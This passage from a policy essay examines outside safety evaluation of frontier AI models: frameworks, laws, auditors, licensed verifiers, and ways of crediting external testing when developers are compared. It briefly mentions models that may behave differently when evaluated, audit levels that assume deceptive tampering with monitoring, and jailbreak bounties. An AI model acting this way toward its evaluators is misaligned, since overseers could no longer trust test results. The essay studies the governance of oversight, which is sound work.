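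The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes a similar view of Chinese models. In a joint report in November 2026, it compared them to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. The report's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The committee also warned that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This concern is reasonable, but no favourable test result could completely resolve it.

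The size of the gap also matters politically. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so an estimate of a few months affects how much caution seems possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She thinks people fear losing a race regardless of benchmark results.

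There are still good reasons to trust the individual measurements. CAISI reported findings in favour of GLM-5.2, confirmed DeepSeek's own score before running its tests, and worked with a foreign institute on Kimi K3. For that comparison, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals were less likely to distort the result. Most importantly, anyone can download an open-weight model and check its results on the public parts of the test.

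Political bias is more likely to affect what CAISI chooses to publish. Its public work contains a lot about the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models and almost nothing about those of Grok, although xAI has an agreement with CAISI.

### Who bears the cost

For hacking, outside testers partly make up for what the developers neglect. Two government institutes have published scores for GLM-5.2 and explained how they got them, which is more than the public knows about many closed models before release. Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek's model also gave users information that the company had not provided.

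The coverage is patchy, however. UK AISI chose models that might be the best open-weight models at hacking, so a weaker model may get no such test. It also warned that its results provide no information about other dangers. In biology, CAISI's finding about GLM-5.2 covers only how many questions the model blocked. Measuring how much its answers would help an attacker would require the kind of expert assessment that SecureBio does for OpenAI.

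Another view is that the developers are free-riding on tests that others pay for. British and American taxpayers fund the institutes, and Fangcun got nothing from DeepSeek. The developers get a free list of faults to fix, and their customers get some reassurance. A company that runs its own tests has to pay for them and may have to publish an embarrassing result. If customers treat both kinds of company alike, the one that runs its own tests is at a disadvantage.

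Running the tests takes little computing, though a developer might say it lacks the resources to do more. Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because it can't get enough advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But UK AISI estimated that one run of its network attack costs only about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Building a realistic test requires experts and costs much more, but any developer can use ExploitBench, which is public.

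It is less clear that outside testing causes the neglect. If UK AISI and CAISI stopped testing, DeepSeek would probably not start publishing weapons tests, and the public would know less. The free-riding argument therefore supports asking developers to do or pay for more testing, rather than asking outsiders to do less.

The harm from late testing also falls mostly on other people. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, its developer loses some reputation, while hospitals and small companies with weak defences face the attacks. Outside tests can't make up for the developer's neglect, because only the developer can delay publication. Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3 left eleven days between the launch and the planned publication of the weights, and the institutes needed only seven to produce a preliminary result. With little extra effort, a developer could give evaluators the weights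 at the start of such an interval and promise not to publish them until it had read and answered the findings.

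## What safety frameworks and laws require

Most outside testing happens because a developer has agreed to it. Developers describe in their safety frameworks when they expect to agree, and a few laws and codes now limit that choice.

### The developers' own wording

Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that its risk reports will cover evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Charnock and colleagues, who compare the three companies' frameworks, note that Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for external evaluations "as appropriate".

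This wording lets the developer decide which models outsiders test, for which risks, with what access and for how long. The developer also partly controls whether an evaluator is available, although OpenAI's phrase sounds stricter because availability is a question of fact. An evaluator who could start with two months' notice may have nobody free with four days' notice. OpenAI named no outside evaluator for GPT-6 Astra's ability to automate AI research, and this wording doesn't rule that out.

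Developers have legitimate reasons to want flexibility about outside testing. Few outsiders could have repeated OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, and a developer required to commission an outside test for every small update would probably start treating the tests as a formality. But a framework could make outside testing the default and require the company to explain each exception, which none of the three phrases does.

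According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, several changes are welcome, but the new governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The wording of OpenAI's framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August.

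### Anthropic's one firm rule

Anthropic's policy requires at least one external reviewer to examine a risk report in one situation, when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report's conclusions.

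The condition on redactions has some protection against abuse. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that it applies, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object. Whether the condition on capability applies depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. This rule had not required the November review in which METR doubted that Anthropic's models were still below the threshold.

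When the rule applies, the reviewer gets the report with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers and has been able to request a review itself, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

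SecureBio's current review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons would not meet these terms if Anthropic used its power to block publication for any reason other than confidentiality. Anthropic also asks for comments within 30 days, less than half the time METR had for its November review. The board can consider a report before the reviewer has finished, though Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished first.

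### What the codes and laws add

The table covers the main government rules in force or enacted, including two Californian laws from September 2026 that apply to the evaluators themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes both Californian laws.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What outsiders must do | From | Exceptions and limits |
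|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, in addition to in-house tests | August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 | Models similar to or safer than one already assessed; no qualified evaluator found |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Audit the developer's compliance every year | 2028 | The audit duty doesn't call for new tests of a model |
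| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nothing; the developer discloses how it uses outsiders | January 2026 | A developer can disclose that it used none |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nothing; the developer publishes its safety framework | January 2027 | No duty to hire an evaluator |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want official status as verifiers | Show expertise, independence and documented methods | 2028 | No developer has to use them |
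| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register with the state | 2029 | No developer has to use them |

The EU has the strongest rule on testing. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance by other means.

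Both exceptions to this rule are sensible, but they give the developer some leeway. One lets a developer skip a repeat outside evaluation for a slightly altered model, but the developer itself judges whether the new version is similar enough. The other covers developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, because such evaluators are scarce. The developer must start looking early, and if it finds nobody, it must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company could still qualify for this exception after offering terms too poor to attract an evaluator.

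OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of how it follows the Code. In it, OpenAI says it "may" seek outside input, which is weaker than the Code's "ensure". The full document may contain a firmer commitment, but the public can't check that.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, which makes it easier to notice when a company used none. But OpenAI's Californian framework is the same document, which says only that it "may" involve outsiders, so OpenAI could leave them out of an assessment without breaking the framework. The RAISE Act also relies mainly on published frameworks.

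### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

The annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 check whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, rather than evaluating what its models can do or tend to do. Kalkar and colleagues describe these audits as assessments of catastrophic risk, but the passage that Charnock and colleagues quote from the law calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

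A developer could pass a compliance audit without any outsider testing its model. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having its own staff run every dangerous-capability test, and to bringing in outsiders where appropriate. The auditor finds from the test records that the staff ran every test on time, and reports full compliance. Nobody outside the company has tested the model or knows whether the staff's tests were any good.

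Auditors would need different skills to catch the mistakes Anthropic made in its first year under its policy. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed, which an auditor could have found by checking dates. Anthropic also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered, and an auditor would need to know how to test models to find that mistake.

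Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also shows a limit of compliance audits, because a developer that writes its own framework can change a rule it has broken so that the same conduct complies.

Audits can also have the perverse effect of giving cautious legal departments a reason to prefer vague wording in frameworks. For example, a promise to give outside evaluators 20 business days before every major release is easy to audit and easy to break, while a promise to involve them "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

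Still, an auditor can find things that an evaluator would miss. An auditor who checked every platform against Anthropic's description of its safeguards might have noticed that the filters on the contractor platforms were off. Audits would also have an outsider do work that companies now often do themselves. OpenAI, for example, assesses the adequacy of its own governance framework every 12 months.

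Anthropic already plans something close to the Illinois audit. About once a year, it will commission a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures. It says the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is all such a review can establish. A law that aimed to have outsiders do more of the testing would also have to require external evaluation, as the EU Code does.

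### Voluntary measures and pending bills in Washington

The US has no federal duty of either kind. The June 2026 executive order on pre-release testing is voluntary, as are the agreements between developers and CAISI.

The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Its signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. OpenAI still cited the accord when it announced its embedded assessors in November, saying they supported its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", ITPro reported. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's arrangements plausibly meet the accord, so it may have given the company an easier standard to point to than Altman's pledge.

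Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department, who would go beyond auditing procedures and check whether the developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced, not enacted, in their survey of legislation as of October.

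Another federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license the verifiers. It would override some state laws on AI and protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection would stop developers from silencing critical verifiers by threatening to sue, but it would also shield careless verifiers.

Assessments every six months would strain existing evaluators. METR's latest review at Anthropic took 11 weeks and covered only one risk.

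### Licensed private verifiers

The federal bills and several state laws build on the same idea, the independent verification organisation. This is a private body that a government licenses to check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety. The states are trying out different versions:

- Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot. They will assess AI systems against standards set by the state, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.
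- Virginia has commissioned a study of whether verifiers would be useful at all.
- An Ohio bill would let verifiers choose which risks they assess, and would let the state withdraw a licence if a verifier lost its independence or its methods went out of date.

Supporters expect licensing to create a stable market for expertise. At present, evaluators get work when developers invite them, so they can't plan far ahead. If the law required regular assessments, evaluators could hire and train people in advance. A licence would also help buyers who can't judge a test themselves, such as insurers or hospitals, tell a serious evaluator from a weak one.

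Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of such organisations. But the survey comes from Fathom, which campaigns for these laws, and support for independent checks in general doesn't help legislators decide which design would work.

Critics expect developers to capture the verifiers who examine them. Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification but think legislators are moving faster than the work of designing it. They point to developers' control over information and to the small pool of experts, many of whom share social and professional circles with developers' staff. These experts may also share the staff's assumptions about which risks matter, and rules on shareholdings cannot remove those assumptions.

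They also object that current laws focus too narrowly on catastrophe. A draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress would have the government intervene only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of an event that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. In their view, this focus lets developers set the agenda and neglects more common harms, such as unfair screening of job applicants. The objection about scope is reasonable, but California's SB 53 uses similar figures, so developers did not simply choose them to suit themselves. Two of the four authors also work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could gain business if verification covered the many companies that use AI as well as the few that build it.

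To prevent capture, they propose that the verifier write down before testing what it wants to find out and what information it needs. The body that licenses verifiers would check that the request was proportionate. If the developer refused to hand something over, it would have to suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets online platforms propose alternatives when researchers request data.

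A verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so developers could no longer get a clean result by withholding information. Apollo Research's similar verdict on GPT-6 Astra did not delay the release, but such a verdict would have more effect if a law required sufficient evidence for approval.

The hardest problem is who pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate payment from evaluation through a common fund whose administrator would select the verifiers. Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier companies, but the developer still hires the auditor, who may want next year's contract. Connecticut's law adds to the incentive for lenient evaluation because a favourable result is worth money to the developer in court, although the developer can choose only verifiers the state has approved.

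A market funded by fees might also favour large consulting firms over groups like METR that refuse payment. Those firms could easily add AI audits to the services they already sell to the same clients. Illinois has until 2028 to deal with this. The simplest change would be for the state to assign each developer an auditor and bill the developer.

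## Counting outside evaluations when developers are compared

Anyone who compares developers has to decide how much credit a company deserves for tests that other people ran. The answer depends on the purpose of the comparison, because people use "how much safety evaluation a developer does" to mean three different things:

- Spending is the effort the developer pays for, whether its own staff or contractors do the work. It shows what the company itself contributes.
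- Scrutiny is all the work that goes into examining the developer's models, whoever pays. It gives a rough idea of how likely someone is to notice a dangerous property.
- Influence is how far the findings change what the developer does. It shows whether noticing a problem makes the models any safer.

A regulator who wants to know whether a company is doing its part should look at how much it spends on safety evaluations. A hospital choosing between two models should care more about how closely each has been examined, since knowing about a fault is equally useful whether a charity or the developer found it. Both also need to know whether evaluations affect the developer's decisions, because a developer can pay for many tests and ignore the results.

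### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and given in full-time equivalents over a year, so two people who each work half the year count as one. Developer A relies entirely on its own staff. Developer B also works with a 20-person evaluator, funded by charitable grants, that divides its time equally among B and three developers other than A.

| Full-time equivalents | Developer A | Developer B |
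|---|---|---|
| In-house evaluators | 40 | 12 |
| Staff who support outside evaluators | 0 | 3 |
| Paid contractors | 0 | 6 |
| Total spending | 40 | 21 |
| Share of the charity-funded evaluator | 0 | 5 |
| Total scrutiny | 40 | 26 |

A leads B by 19 on spending and by 14 on scrutiny. If B were credited with all 20 of the evaluator's staff, its total would rise to 41, overtaking A. The same method would also credit each of the other three developers with 20 people, so the evaluator's staff would be counted as 80.

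A better argument for giving B more than a quarter is that once the evaluator has built a test, it can run it on all four developers' models with little extra work. Suppose 8 of the 20 people build shared tests and the other 12 apply them, three at each developer. B's models then benefit from the work of 11 people, which brings B's total to 32, still below A's 40. This method fairly describes how well outsiders have tested B's models, but the four developers' outside counts then add up to more than the evaluator's 20 people. Equal shares suit a ranking better because they are easier to check.

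Counting B's three support staff is reasonable, because without them outside evaluators would lose time to missing accounts and broken tools. But the support staff don't test anything, so they should have their own line. Scrutiny of B would be 23 without them.

Comparisons of spending on evaluation should account for company size. If A has 4,000 employees and B has 700, A's effort equals 1% of its workforce and B's equals 3%, so B is trying harder for its size. Comparisons of how much scrutiny models receive don't need this adjustment, because the size of the company that built a model doesn't change how dangerous it is.

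None of these figures measures how much outside evaluators influence a developer. Suppose developer A's evaluators report 50 serious problems in a year and A fixes 20, while B's evaluators report 30 and B fixes 27. B has fixed more problems, even though its evaluators reported fewer. Counting fixes is still crude, because a developer could accept the recommendations that are easy to carry out and ignore the hard ones. It would help to sort findings by severity, as METR does in its reviews, and to publish reasons for declining a recommendation, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

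Real outside engagements look small when measured in staff time. Apollo Research's six evaluators at OpenAI, working for four months, come to two full-time equivalents. SecureBio's 22 hours of questioning GPT-5.5 come to less than 4% of one person's working year, even if all three scientists were there throughout. But the amount of time spent on work is a poor measure of its quality. The SecureBio scientists needed their expertise to recognise an unpublished study in the model's answer.

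### Rules for hard cases

The table proposes how to count five kinds of work that a simple headcount would get wrong.

| Case | Spending | Scrutiny | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractors | Count in full | Count in full, marked as commissioned | Count the changes that follow |
| Free evaluators | Count only the developer's support costs | Count the time spent on this developer | Count the changes that follow |
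| Secret government tests | Count only the developer's support costs | Count what the institute confirms | Count only changes the institute confirms |
| Open-weight models tested without the developer's help | Count nothing | Count in full, usually as work after release | Count only if the developer responds |
| Access that exposes secrets | Count staff time and equipment | Count the evaluators' time and state the depth of access | Count the changes that follow |

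Contractors' work needs its own label because the developer decides what the results mean. Anthropic's spending included payments to the participants who drafted plans for its bioweapons trial, but they were subjects of the experiment and did not examine the model. When an external evaluator such as Apollo charges a fee, the developer's spending should include the fee, and the scrutiny total should include the evaluator's time only once.

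A developer shouldn't get spending credit for a donor's money. It should get some credit for giving evaluators free use of its models, but it sets the price of that use, so the credit should equal what the computing cost the developer. That is probably well below what a customer would have paid.

Secret government tests are harder to count. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some findings by CAISI and UK AISI stay internal because the institutes prefer it. Ignoring such tests would penalise a developer for the government's secrecy, but taking the developer's word would let it claim almost anything. The institute that ran a test could confirm which model it tested, when, and roughly how many people took part, without publishing findings. Until it does, the comparison can give a range. If B claims a classified test that took two full-time equivalents, scrutiny of B is between 26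 and 28. The same rule would work for NNSA's evaluations of nuclear risk.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro counts as scrutiny of the model, but not as effort by DeepSeek. DeepSeek arguably earned some credit by publishing the weights, which gave outsiders deeper access than they get to most closed models, though only after the model was public. Listing work done before and after release separately would show when outsiders had access, and a separate figure for each developer's own spending would stop one that free-rides on other people's tests from looking diligent.

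Charnock and colleagues recommend giving embedded evaluators employee-like access. This may cost the developer little more than laptops, desks and staff time, but it also puts valuable secrets at risk. Any monetary estimate of that risk would be a guess, and the developer would have a reason to guess high. It is better to leave the risk out of the developer's spending figure and give the developer credit for the depth of access.

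Bounties, which reward people who find flaws, don't fit the table. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on five biology questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. If a hundred people try and fail, the developer pays nothing even though its safeguards have been tested extensively. Usually only the participants know how long they worked. The number of participants and of successful attacks would be more informative than an invented figure for staff time.

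### How deep the scrutiny goes

Five people with ordinary customer access can learn much less than five people who can read training records and interview staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference. A level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not whether the conclusion is favourable, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

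| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, and some internal information | Undisclosed models, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across several teams | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
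| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1 they largely accept what the company says. At AAL-2 they rerun a sample of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. At AAL-3 they watch major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company has to pay. At AAL-4 they assume that a company with plenty of resources is actively trying to deceive them, and they even check the hardware for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think countries might need this level to verify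 an agreement between the US and China.

The higher levels also cover more of the company. Auditors can assess a flagship product correctly and still give a misleading picture of its developer, which may have other models with fewer safeguards or more powerful tools. For example, an audit of Claude Mythos 5 alone would not have covered Anthropic's more capable, unreleased "Model 2".

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were very unsure. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several contributors to their report work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers followed this advice. The levels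 are still useful because a reader can check an engagement against them without trusting anyone's motives.

By these descriptions, SecureBio's four business days with GPT-6 Astra were too short even for AAL-1. METR's 11-week review of automated research at Anthropic had much of the internal data and many of the interviews expected at AAL-2, but it covered only one risk. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, though the list of approved employees limits what Apollo can learn about how the company works. METR's newer arrangement at Anthropic goes further in some ways, but it excludes information about model architecture, so it probably falls short of AAL-3's full access.

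Tests of open-weight models don't fit any of the levels. CAISI had all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters, as an AAL-3 auditor would, but had almost no inside information about the company. Recording access to the model and access to the company separately would therefore be clearer.

Nobody has shown how many weeks of work at AAL-1 equal one week at AAL-2, so there is no established basis for multiplying staff time by the assurance level to get a single score. For some questions, no amount of work at AAL-1 would be enough. For example, a thousand people without access to training records could not establish what the developer had rewarded. In the invented example, reporting that B got five full-time equivalents of outside scrutiny at AAL-2 would be more useful than converting this into points.

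### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, gives them letter grades. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Outside experts graded the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

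Outside testing falls under the "risk assessment" domain, which has six indicators. Three cover the developer's own tests. The other three cover whether independent experts reviewed those tests, whether outsiders tested the model before release, and whether the company pays bounties. If an expert weighted all six equally, outside work would make up half of the domain grade, or a twelfth of the overall grade. Even raising the whole risk-assessment grade from C+ to B+ would add only about 0.17 to a developer's overall score, on a scale up to 4.3.

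The grading instructions also make external review a condition of good marks. An A requires independent review, a B allows for "limited external review", and the description of a D includes having no external review. A developer with excellent in-house tests but no external review would therefore struggle to get a high grade if the experts followed the instructions closely.

| Developer | Outside testers named for its flagship model | Risk assessment | Overall |
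|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Seven, including Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and both government institutes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | C+ | C |
| Meta | Eight, including Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and Deloitte | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | None | F | D- |
| Alibaba | None found | F | D- |
| xAI | None found | D- | F |
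| DeepSeek and Mistral | None found | F | F |

The number of testers didn't determine the grades, since Meta named eight and did worse than Anthropic, which named one. This is sensible, because a list of names is weak evidence of how much work anyone did. However, the institute didn't collect data on the testers' staff time, so the experts couldn't measure the work either. Apollo Research appears under three companies, and a reader could easily credit each of them with all of Apollo, the same mistake that put Developer B ahead of Developer A.

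The index also shows how comparing developers one model at a time can leave out outside work. The Future of Life Institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies on independent review of a developer's own tests, although METR had by then published several reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. Those reviews probably didn't count because the indicator covered Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 4.7, while METR had reviewed the assessments of Opus 4.6 and earlier models. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 separately, partly to save its limited staff for a longer assessment of OpenAI. A release-by-release comparison could count that choice against OpenAI, although the longer assessment may well reveal more.

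The institute asks about independence separately from the amount of testing. This is a good way to handle paid evaluators, because readers who don't think payment limits independence can still see that the tests took place. In its survey answer, OpenAI listed only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it. The index counts payment by OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a limit on their testers' independence.

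The grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text. The institute admits it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. The grades also predate the embedded evaluators who arrived in the autumn.

### A rating of promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated what companies promise in twelve published safety frameworks. They did this for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, using 65 weighted criteria in four equally important groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs itself. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would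 score 54%.

For some criteria in this rating, Stelling and colleagues score two ways of reaching the same goal and keep the higher score. A company that does not promise robust evaluations of its own can therefore get full marks if it commits to getting them from third parties.

Third-party replication of safeguard tests also has its own weight, apparently 30% of the broader criterion it belongs to. That criterion is only part of one of the four groups, so replication can make up at most 7.5% of the total score, and a company could leave it out of its framework and lose few points.

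The companies scored poorly on outside scrutiny. None of the twelve promised not to interfere with external evaluators' findings, so all scored zero on that criterion. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored highest on outside checks of safeguards against misuse, at 25% each, and both left themselves free to skip the checks. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

A rating of promises can't show whether a company kept them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company could also score well by promising an audit and then choosing an incompetent auditor. The rating covers the older, May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so it doesn't account for the rule on external review of heavily redacted risk reports.

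These limits help explain why the two comparisons disagree. Meta scored 21% for its framework and Google DeepMind 20%, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Meta's framework contained more detailed commitments on some points, but the index also covers research, published tests and other things companies have done. Neither comparison includes what developers spend on evaluation or systematically tracks what they changed because of an outsider's findings.

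### Does credit for outside work reward outsourcing?

If outside work counted in full towards a single score, a developer could cut its own evaluators and rely on a charity to replace them. Suppose Developer B dismisses 6 of its 12 in-house evaluators and the charity-funded evaluator assigns 6 more people to B. Scrutiny of B stays at 26, but B's spending falls from 21 to 15. The cut would be visible in separate figures but would not change a single score based on scrutiny.

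If B replaced the six with paid contractors instead, neither total would change, but B might still lose the head start that in-house evaluators have. This is another reason to list staff and contractors separately. But a company that replaces six in-house generalists with six contracted virologists may get better biology tests for the same money.

The objection is stronger against the rule of keeping the higher of two scores. That rule makes sense if the only question is whether somebody competent will assess a risk, but it gives a developer no extra credit for using both in-house and outside testers, who together usually catch more faults than either team alone. Suppose in-house testers would miss a certain fault 30% of the time and outsiders would miss it 40% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 12% of the time. In practice the teams share some assumptions,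 so the figure would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 30%.

### Does ignoring outside work reward secrecy?

If only in-house evaluators counted, A would lead B by 40 to 12. B would get no credit for the three people who support outsiders, the secrets it puts at risk, or the criticism outsiders may publish. An adviser who cared only about B's ranking would tell it to end the arrangement and make the support staff evaluators.

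Such a ranking would also depend on headcounts, which most developers don't publish and outsiders can't check. Outside evaluators at least have their own records of the work.

This objection is right about the incentive, but it doesn't justify adding donors' work to a developer's spending. B gets fair credit if the comparison shows 26 for scrutiny and states how deep the outsiders' access was.

A comparison that deducts marks for every fault an outside evaluator finds can penalize developers for being open, and give them a reason to invite fewer or more lenient evaluators. A fairer method credits a developer for allowing outside scrutiny, whatever the result, and judges it by how it responds to the findings.

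Most of the missing data would be easy to collect. The Future of Life Institute already asks companies about their safety staff, and could ask for separate counts of in-house evaluators, support staff and contractors. Outside evaluators could publish how much staff time they spent on each developer, which would rarely reveal a secret. Readers could also check developers' claims against these figures. If four developers each reported 12 full-time equivalents of help from the same 20-person evaluator, the total would be 48, so at least one report must be wrong.
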